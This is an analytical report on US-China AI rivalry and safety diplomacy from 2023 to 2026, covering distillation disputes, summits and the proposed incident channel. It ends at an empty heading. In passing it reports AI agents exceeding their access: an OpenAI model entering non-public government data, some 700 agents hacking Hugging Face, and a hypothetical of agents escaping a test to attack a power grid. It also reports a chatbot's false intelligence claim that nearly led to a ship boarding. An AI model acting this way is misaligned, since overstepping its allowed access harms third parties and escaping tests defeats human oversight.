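It helps to ask of each act who decided on it and whether that actor lost anything.

| Act | Who decided | Cost to those who took part | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State chip funds | Central government | State banks tie up capital | Command |
| Limits on H200 imports | Central government | Developers lose chips they asked for | Command |
| Half of new chipmaking tools to be Chinese | Central government | Factories use weaker machines | Command |
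| DeepSeek's code for Ascend | DeepSeek, with official encouragement | Engineers' time, repaid in access to chips | Mostly a trade |
| Alliance of model and chip makers | Companies | None yet visible | Weak evidence of choice |
| Renting Nvidia chips abroad | Companies | None; they gain | Free riding |

In this record, the more an act required participants to sacrifice, the more likely it was that Beijing had ordered it. Chinese executives may still be loyal. Some may welcome an order that also binds their competitors, because it assures them that they won't be the only ones struggling with worse chips. People in public goods games often behave this way, contributing when they expect others to. But outside observers couldn't distinguish a company with such motives from one that merely obeys.

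The timing fits competition over AI better than general tension between the two countries. Beijing told companies to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025, after tariffs had fallen sharply from their April peak. The reports of rules on state-funded data centres and chip factories came in November and December, after Trump and Xi had agreed on a truce. If pooling followed general tension, it should have stopped rising by late 2026, and there is little sign of that beyond the small opening for H200s. Competition over AI, by contrast, did not ease. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that Beijing became stricter once Huawei had chips to sell.

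### How American companies cooperate against distillation

American developers compete in the open and take fewer orders from their government than Chinese developers do. Their clearest joint action against Chinese competitors concerns distillation, in which a developer sends another company's stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer can then gain some of the stronger model's abilities for far less than they cost to develop.

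In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Sharing helps because whoever runs a campaign can move to another company's model when one company closes their accounts. But uncertainty about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, kept the companies from sharing much.

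This is voluntary and directed at outsiders, so it resembles the parochial pattern more closely than anything in the Chinese record. However, it requires very little sacrifice from the three companies. Each loses customers if a cheap imitation of any leading model goes on sale, so even a purely selfish company would have reason to take part.

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the practice went back to at least late 2024 and took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). They said the companies had sent requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access and had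 bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and said that the two countries should cooperate more on AI. The commerce ministry responded more sharply, saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, that Washington was applying a double standard, and that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in talks that July.

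Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation has helped China. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that such figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The accusation also doesn't show that the Chinese companies pooled their efforts. Beijing could have known about the distillation without directing it, and each company could have copied American models for its own benefit.

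### Disputes among the American companies

The same American companies otherwise fight over staff, trade secrets and access to each other's models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and his company xAI sued it in 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice in the industry, and China's commerce ministry later said much the same about distillation.

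National security concerns have not stopped American AI companies from competing with each other. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic because the company would not drop certain limits on military use of its models. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

American companies also cooperate on work that is not aimed at a foreign rival. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each ran on the other's models. This cooperation may be an example of Jordan and colleagues' finding that people contribute just as much towards an ordinary goal as they do against a competitor.

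The US government has pooled money too. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories, not much less than China's third chip fund, and in August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. The main difference between the two countries is that Beijing makes its developers go without better foreign chips. Washington has no need to do this because the best chips are American designs. A leading position doesn't seem to require consolidation, since SpaceX built Colossus 2 to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

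### What a consolidation index would have to count

To compare countries or years, a researcher needs a measure of consolidation that does more than add up announcements. Its most important component is what each actor gives up, after subsidies. Suppose a Chinese developer could do a job on Nvidia chips for 100 yuan or on Ascend chips for 140, and its province pays 25 of the difference. If the developer chooses Ascend, it gives up 15 yuan. If Beijing has barred the Nvidia chips, the 15 yuan is still a sacrifice, but the measure should record it as compulsory. If American controls prevent the developer from getting Nvidia chips, it gives up nothing by using Ascend, since the alternative is no chips at all.

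The index would also have to count what competitors share, such as code, engineers' time and warnings about attacks. It should give less weight to anything outsiders can use equally well. DeepSeek's Ascend code would then score higher than its Nvidia code, and the distillation warnings would score higher than either because only members receive them.

A measure of consolidation has to subtract signs of division, such as idle local data centres, poached staff and lawsuits between competitors, which are all fairly easy to record. Price wars are harder to score because low prices hurt the companies but spread AI through the economy, which is a goal of the AI Plus plan. Each item should be measured relative to the industry's size, since an AI sector that doubles in a year will have more alliances and more lawsuits even if nobody's behaviour changes.

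Commanded and voluntary pooling need separate scores. Averaging them would give China a middling score and hide the difference between its government, which pools a great deal, and its companies, which pool much less by choice. The United States would score low on commanded pooling, and its score for voluntary pooling would depend largely on exchanges of information that require little from the participants.

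The Nvidia chips in Hong Kong could provide a good test of the voluntary score. If Beijing let them all in, developers would probably buy both Nvidia and Ascend chips for a while because both are scarce, so Ascend sales alone would be weak evidence of loyalty. But if DeepSeek still waited a year or more for its order of 160,000 Ascend chips when it could get Nvidia's immediately, that would be much better evidence of loyalty than anything it has done so far.

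## Safety dialogue between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have discussed the risks of AI since 2023, with a break in 2025. By December 2026 both had publicly confirmed two specific commitments. One is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other is to set up the incident channel, a line through which each government can warn the other of a serious AI accident.

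### First contacts in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister of science and signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, the European Union and about 25 other countries. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, but it committed the signatories to little more than further research and meetings.

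Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They also restored military contacts, which China had cut off in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

The AI talks took another six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met in Geneva with a Chinese delegation led by the head of the foreign ministry's North American department. In separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

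Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders wanted humans to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not made this commitment with the United States before, although Washington had adopted the policy for its own weapons in 2022.

The commitment was easy to make, since neither government had announced any plan to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon. It still allows a president to decide within minutes on the advice of an AI warning system, because the president remains formally in control. Neither side can check what software the other uses.

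### No talks in 2025, and a return in 2026

The two governments held no AI dialogue in 2025. When Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, the Chinese account listed AI among several fields in which the two countries could cooperate, but no cooperation on AI followed that year.

Talks became likely again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the visit, a Chinese spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). But the two governments did not formalise the idea at the time (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two sides' accounts of the summit and finds that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine, and that they meant different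 things by "stability".

The two countries discussed AI again in the July talks, where Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation. That month, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for what would be the first AI dialogue under Trump.

The dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng as part of the eighth round of trade talks. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) is slightly misleading, because the Geneva meeting came first. The Chinese commerce ministry said only that the New York dialogue was the first on AI within the trade talks.

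Moving the subject into the trade talks gave it to Bessent and He, who meet regularly and are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva. But they also bargain over tariffs and rare earths, so either side can more easily tie progress on AI safety to something unrelated.

### The American and Chinese texts of September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The table compares what they wrote about AI. The American wording comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

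| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

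The texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. The difference in names is probably harmless, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers usually use the term only for AI that far exceeds human abilities. If an official read the American term that way, an attack by an ordinary hacking program might not count as an SI incident, though it would still count as an AI incident under the Chinese text.

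The dates matter more, because an exchange in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Neither text specifies who must take part. IANS thought the "next exchange" probably meant the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. If so, neither government had promised a separate session of officials or experts.

Chinese officials described the result more broadly than the list did. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). American officials were more guarded. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

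The governments also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but that some experts valued the working groups it created because they could keep problems from escalating.

### What the incident channel is for

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and attack a Chinese electricity company's computers. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American data centres and suspect the US military. If Washington quickly explains what happened and says which machines to block, it may prevent retaliation. But Washington could send the same message after a deliberate attack, so Beijing would need a way to check it.

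Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok quote, thinks a channel could help without much trust because both sides need only accept that they share certain vulnerabilities. He says the two sides would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group is less optimistic about quick results and expects substance "only after mutual trust is built".

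I find Sun more convincing on simple warnings and Chen on anything that reveals how a model works. Bornstein and Gilula's experiment supports this distinction, since groups that met their rivals made peace in the fear game but not in the greed game. A warning about an accident mostly addresses fear, whereas technical details could help a competitor.

### Who staffs it and what triggers an alert

Neither government has said publicly who staffs the channel. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries "are establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The channel apparently wasn't finished, then, six weeks after the summit. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still did not specify who would answer an alert, what would trigger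 one or what the other side should do next.

In September, Bessent proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. In November, he described the trigger as serious incidents involving either side's models, which could cover much more.

The difference could determine whether Washington has to report an accident to Beijing. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service, and in July some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither accident clearly threatened China's national security, so Washington might not have had to report them under the September wording, but it might have had to report both under the November wording.

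Governments also depend on companies to tell them what has gone wrong. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up the alert system, but that it lacks private-sector involvement. If OpenAI or DeepSeek takes a month to discover an accident, or hides it, the governments will not be able to warn each other promptly, even over a well-staffed line.

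Earlier direct lines between the two countries have often failed when needed. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In both cases Chinese leaders were angry and may have preferred not to talk. An AI incident that damaged China could produce the same reaction.

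### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for about an hour. According to Xinhua, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he opposed strong regulations to control the technology.

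The next day Bessent reported something more specific. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's report of the interview contains three versions of the agreement:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

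These three versions would restrict militaries very differently. Many warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a human would react too slowly. The broadest version could forbid automatic firing, while the other two probably would not. A military could satisfy the narrowest version by having a general approve an operation and then letting drones choose every target.

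Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention an agreement on military AI. Beijing may have agreed privately, or Bessent may have described a general remark by Xi as a commitment. Until China confirms it, the Shenzhen agreement is weaker evidence than the Lima statement, which covered less but appeared in both governments' accounts.

It's unclear whether officials held a separate AI session that month. The governments had announced no date by 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview mentions such a session. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). So officials had some contact besides the leaders' meetings, but the promised exchange may have been no more than part of the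 hour in Shenzhen.

Bessent had wanted a fuller agenda, and EconoTimes reports that he expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject. Checks before release could slow companies down, so agreeing to them would require a real sacrifice.

### Grading the depth of the dialogue

A scale with four grades helps to separate talk from results:

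1. **Meeting held.** Officials or leaders discussed AI. A promise to meet again does not raise the grade.
2. **Text agreed.** Both governments published the same commitment.
3. **Procedure working.** Named people have used or tested what the text promised.
4. **Behaviour changed.** A government or company did something costly that it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a model or reporting an embarrassing accident.

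| Contact | Grade | Why it is not higher |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Meeting held | The leaders promised only talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Meeting held | No joint statement or second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Text agreed | No procedure for checking the promise |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Meeting held | The leaders promised only talks |
| July talks, 2026 | Meeting held | No reported agreement |
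| New York, September 2026 | Meeting held | Washington proposed an alert system |
| Washington, September 2026 | Text agreed | No evidence that the channel is working |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Meeting held | China has not confirmed Bessent's account |

The grades are judgements based on public evidence. If the two governments have secretly tested the incident channel, the Washington summit deserves a 3. The fourth grade is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what a government would have done without the dialogue. The Lima statement may have stopped China from automating part of its nuclear command, but nobody outside the Chinese government could know whether it did.

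### Why counts of meetings and demands for a treaty both mislead

The table lists one meeting in 2023, two in 2024, none in 2025 and five in 2026. Despite the increase in meetings, cooperation was no deeper in 2026 than in 2024, since the highest grade in both years is an agreed text. I would still rank the incident channel above the Lima statement, because it promises something that officials can build and test.

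Counting announcements also overstates progress when governments announce the same thing repeatedly. Beijing announced in May that there would be a dialogue. Bessent said on 20 September that it had been established, and the two governments' texts announced the same thing a few days later. In November, Bessent described it as new. A researcher might count these as four steps, but they all concern one dialogue, whose next session may never have taken place.

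The count also depends on which meetings qualify. If one mention of AI in a summit account is enough, Busan qualifies and 2025 has a meeting. If the meeting must be devoted to AI, only Geneva in the table clearly qualifies, because the New York dialogue was part of a trade round.

Requiring a treaty makes the opposite mistake, because every year from 2023 to 2026 would score zero. A year without any talks would look the same as one in which the governments agreed on an incident channel. Treaties also take a long time, and governments can reduce some risks without them. For example, a warning that arrives within an hour may prevent a military crisis even if no law required it.

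### Did dialogue fall as rivalry rose?

The official record only partly supports the prediction of less dialogue. The two governments did not talk about AI in the spring of 2025, when tariffs peaked, and they resumed talks on it about seven months after the truce of October 2025. The prediction therefore holds fairly well for general tension in these two years.

It does worse if rivalry means competition over AI, which did not ease in 2026. The Biden years don't fit well either, because the two governments opened their dialogue while the conflict over technology was growing. In fact, Washington often tightened its controls within weeks of discussing AI with Beijing:

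| American restriction | Nearby contact on AI |
|---|---|
| Wider chip controls, October 2023 | Woodside, four weeks later |
| Revoked licences to supply Huawei, May 2024 | Geneva, one week later |
| Wider controls on tools and memory, December 2024 | Lima, two weeks earlier |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Shenzhen, three days later |

In these four cases, the two sides kept talking while they competed for advantage. This is good evidence against the strong version of the claim about rivals, which predicts that even useful talks that require little of either side will decline.

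The 2025 gap in dialogue is the best evidence for the strong version, since exchanging accident warnings would have required little from either side. But the gap began when the United States changed presidents, and the new administration was sceptical of AI safety talks in general, so rivalry alone may not have caused it.

### Scientists' dialogues

Scientists cannot commit their governments, but they kept talking during the gap in official talks. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior researchers, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States and Andrew Yao of China. It began in Britain in October 2023 and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

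At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that an AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Others concerned AI systems seeking power, deceiving their developers, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious cyberattacks. These red lines are much more specific than anything the two governments have agreed on.

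Other unofficial meetings are closer to government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, where former officials can try out proposals that serving officials can't yet make. In 2023, people from American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, met Chinese experts privately in Geneva.

All of this dialogue takes place between the blocs and requires little of either, which fits the weak version of the claim. It's hard to say how much it has influenced policy. The Lima statement resembles ideas that scholars on both sides had discussed for years, but governments could have reached such a simple principle on their own. The scientists who attend are among those most worried about AI, so their agreement does not show that typical researchers in either country would accept the same limits.

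### The network of safety institutes

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The network included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The members agreed to work on common methods for testing models.

China had no single institute that could have joined at the time. In February 2025 Chinese research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent them abroad, but China remained outside the network. In June 2025 the United States changed its own institute's emphasis and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of the center's tasks was to assess models from adversaries. That September it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less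 capable and less secure than American ones.

The network looks like parochial cooperation, since members share expertise and outsiders do not attend its meetings. But members publish much of their work, and a Chinese developer can use a published test as easily as a Japanese developer can. China mainly misses what is not published, such as early results and the habit of working together. Members have security reasons to keep some of this within the group, because a test for dangerous hacking ability also shows people how to look for that ability.

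Companies have joined shared safety commitments across the US–China divide more easily than governments have. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight months later, the US government still put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

### Summits in Paris and Delhi

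Countries did not split neatly into American and Chinese sides at the later AI summits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against partnering with authoritarian governments, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, as did about 60 others, including the US allies Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

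A year later, the United States and China endorsed the declaration of the Delhi summit, along with more than 80 other countries. This is weak evidence that the two had moved closer on safety, because the declaration was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. Kratsios also repeated at the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. According to Stan, the United States has since asked the G20 not to govern AI.

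Signatures on the Bletchley, Paris and Delhi declarations are also a poor measure of cooperation on safety. China signed all three and the United States signed two, but none required a developer to change a model.

### The United Nations and China's world AI organisation

In 2024 the two governments still supported each other's nonbinding resolutions on AI at the United Nations. In March China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

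This changed under Trump. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. In February 2026, 117 countries, including China and many American allies, voted to approve the panel's members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel includes American and Chinese scientists, so it connects experts from both blocs even though the US government opposes it.

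China is also building its own organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

Beijing presents this effort as open to everyone, and it may help countries that cannot afford to build their own models. But the United States is unlikely to join an organisation led from Shanghai, and China has good commercial reasons to want other countries to adopt its models and standards. I expect the effort to deepen the division between the blocs if members have to choose between Chinese and American systems, but not if they can use both. Many members probably will use both, since countries such as Malaysia already buy from both sides.

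### The case that talks serve American security

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends the talks as a source of information about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her argument that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Without it, she says, the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

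This is a strong argument for attending, but it makes dialogue a way to compete. A government that sends experts to learn about its rival's weaknesses is not contributing to a public good for both blocs. China can do the same, and it may learn more because American companies are ahead. The motive matters for the test because governments could hold more meetings, mainly to gather information, without cooperating more.

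A less competitive argument for the incident channel is that it could give Washington early warning if an AI escaped from a Chinese data centre and attacked American computers. The channel does not require the United States to slow its companies or sell more chips, so even a government that cares only about its own citizens has reason to want it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes, though he warns that distrust could slow even these.

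### The case that talks give Beijing cover or leverage

Sceptics worry about what China might ask for in return for cooperation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Trump–Xi Summit*, written before the Beijing meeting in May 2026, accepts limited cooperation that advances American interests but opposes any outcome that would strengthen China's strategic position, reduce American leverage or undermine allies. It discusses the summit in general, but its argument also applies to AI. The Chinese delegation used a safety meeting in Geneva to complain about American restrictions, and Beijing could make its cooperation depend on getting more chips.

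China has used dialogue as leverage before. It cut off military talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. If Washington comes to rely on the incident channel, Beijing could threaten to close it during the next dispute.

So far there is little sign that this has worked for AI. Twelve days before the New York talks, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but He Lifeng still attended. Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, but Xi still called for coordination on safety. Either Beijing values the talks for their own sake or it expects to gain more from them later.

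One worry is that the talks could help China appear responsible while its companies go on copying American models or supplying hackers. This would harm the United States mainly if it made Washington or its allies less vigilant, and there's no sign that the AI talks have done so. The day after Shenzhen, Bessent praised the agreement on military decisions and, in the same interview, called for American labs to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

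Chinese sceptics suspect the same of Washington. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media described the warnings as fearmongering meant to keep the United States ahead, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage.

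The summit planned for Miami in mid-December is the next good test of leverage, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 and the two leaders have not settled its future. If Beijing offers to start operating the incident channel in return for chips or lower tariffs, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

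## Other explanations, and the Cold War as a comparison

American coercion, rewards for allies, companies' profits, bargaining between leaders and the growing danger of AI may each explain part of the change in allied controls and safety talks between 2018 and 2026. These explanations are hard to separate from rivalry because rivalry can work through some of them. For example, if Washington presses its allies harder when it fears China more, allied controls will rise with rivalry even if no ally has become more loyal.

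### Coercion through control of key technology

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that economic networks tend to develop a few hubs through which most money, goods or information pass. A government with legal authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home can watch what goes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use for international payments, provided they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off.

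If coercion of this kind drives allied export controls, the controls should match the reach of American law. Allies would restrict goods that contain American technology, act soon after Washington widens its rules, and keep selling whatever those rules can't cover.

The Dutch decision on EUV in 2019 doesn't fit, because American rules didn't cover the machine. The quick Dutch and Japanese updates in January 2025 fit well. The January 2023 agreement is harder to classify. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress", with "hammers in the background". That is one anonymous account, but it makes Dutch cooperation look less willing than it does in the public record.

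Coercion explains the timing less well, because Washington has claimed authority over some foreign-made goods since 1959. It used that authority far more often after 2018, and its rivalry with China is the obvious reason.

### Side payments

A side payment is a reward that one member of a group gives another for cooperating. If allies adopt controls because of such rewards, those that receive the most should restrict the most and should loosen their controls when the rewards stop.

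South Korea is the clearest case against this. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Biden administration put the coalition's solidarity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness when it granted waivers for Samsung's, SK Hynix's and TSMC's plants in China. South Korea adopted no comparable controls of its own in return, so the waivers secured at most its tolerance of American rules.

The exemptions of December 2024 worked better, but they combined a reward with a threat. Compensating ASML for its lost sales would be a cleaner test because it would carry no threat.

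### Companies' commercial interests

A government that mainly protects its companies will give up sales whose loss would cost them little and defend the rest. This explanation predicts that a country will restrict some goods and not others, even when Washington wants all of them restricted.

Commercial interest explains the size of each ally's sacrifice better than loyalty does. In the Netherlands, ASML could use other sales to make up much of what the 2023 controls cost it. South Korea, which had more to lose, did less. The chairman of SK Hynix said of giving up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." But commercial interest doesn't explain why the allies restricted anything at all, since a government that cared only about sales would have let ASML ship the EUV machine.

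### Bargaining between leaders

If leaders trade chip controls for other things, the controls should loosen when they strike a deal, whether or not the military threat has changed. American behaviour in 2025 fits this prediction closely. In the spring, the Trump administration restricted sales to China of chip-design software and Nvidia's H20 chip. By August it had allowed sales of both again, reportedly because China had relaxed its controls on critical minerals.

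The Dutch and Japanese kept their controls while Washington made these deals, so leaders' bargains explain American controls much better than allied ones.

They also explain only part of the safety dialogue. If Beijing had agreed to discuss AI in return for chips, the two sides should have discussed chips in New York in September 2026. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. New American chip rules also did not disrupt the Shenzhen summit two months later. Trade bargaining probably did determine the setting, since Scott Bessent and He Lifeng were already meeting about tariffs.

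### A danger to both sides

The shared danger of AI could explain the talks even if the rivalry has not changed. If so, talks should follow advances and accidents in AI and concentrate on risks to both countries.

Officials gave reasons of this kind in 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *US & China Just Agreed On Something*, from the anonymous newsletter Prompt Guy (2026), also quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The Chinese account of the Washington summit said that "AI must be kept under human control". Beijing had voiced similar worries in a 2021 position paper on military AI, which warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflicts.

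Officials tend to describe any talks as serving a common interest, so events are better evidence than their statements. Chow reports that in April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern at high levels in both countries. A month later the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue.

That spring a mistake by an AI system also nearly caused a confrontation. 虎嗅网 relays a CNN report that American intelligence analysts used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst found the chatbot's claim baseless.

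CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. The governments had been planning the talks since July, so the publicity can't have prompted them, but American officials may have had the incident in mind. Neither government has publicly connected the incident to the talks.

However, AI also became more capable in 2025, when the governments held no AI talks. In September 2026, the same month Bessent proposed the alert system, Trump called warnings about AI a hoax. Danger alone was evidently not enough to start talks. The most likely explanation is that stronger AI gave the two governments a reason to talk and the trade truce made it easier to start. Mythos and the truce both came before the May 2026 agreement, so it is unclear from the dates which mattered more.

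### The timing test

The table sets the periods of rivalry beside new allied controls and official talks on AI.

| Period | General tension | New allied controls | AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Rising | The Dutch stop the EUV sale | None |
| 2020–January 2025 | High, with a growing conflict over technology | Most Dutch and Japanese controls | Agreed in 2023, first held in May 2024 |
| February–April 2025 | Highest | None comparable | None |
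| May–October 2025 | Lower, then rising in October | None comparable | None |
| November 2025–December 2026 | Lower in trade, unclear in AI | None comparable | Five meetings and the incident channel |

General tension between the United States and China rose in 2018 and 2019, jumped in early 2025 and fell after October 2025. Allied sacrifice rose after the 2018–2019 increase, as predicted, but not after the 2025 jump. New controls were rare after tension fell, which also fits the prediction, but they had already become rare before the fall.

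In its first few months, the second Trump administration pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML from servicing machines in China, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Neither country is known to have adopted a general ban. A lack of requests therefore does not seem to explain why allies did nothing in 2025.

The prediction about dialogue did better. As predicted, the two governments held no AI talks when tension peaked and resumed them after it fell. The first rise in tension, in 2018, can't test this prediction because there were no official AI talks to lose.

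Two of the three predictions about allied controls were therefore correct, as were both predictions about dialogue. Guessing by coin toss would do at least as well half the time for controls and a quarter of the time for dialogue. If rivalry means competition over AI, the result for dialogue is worse, because talks began in 2024 and increased in 2026 while that competition continued.

There are even fewer independent cases than the table suggests, because one ally dominates the bloc. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 came from the same negotiation with Washington, so they are closer to one observation than two. Several causes also changed at once. In spring 2025, rivalry with China peaked as the United States imposed tariffs on its allies under a new administration sceptical of safety talks. The Cold War provides a longer record.

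### How CoCom changed with tension

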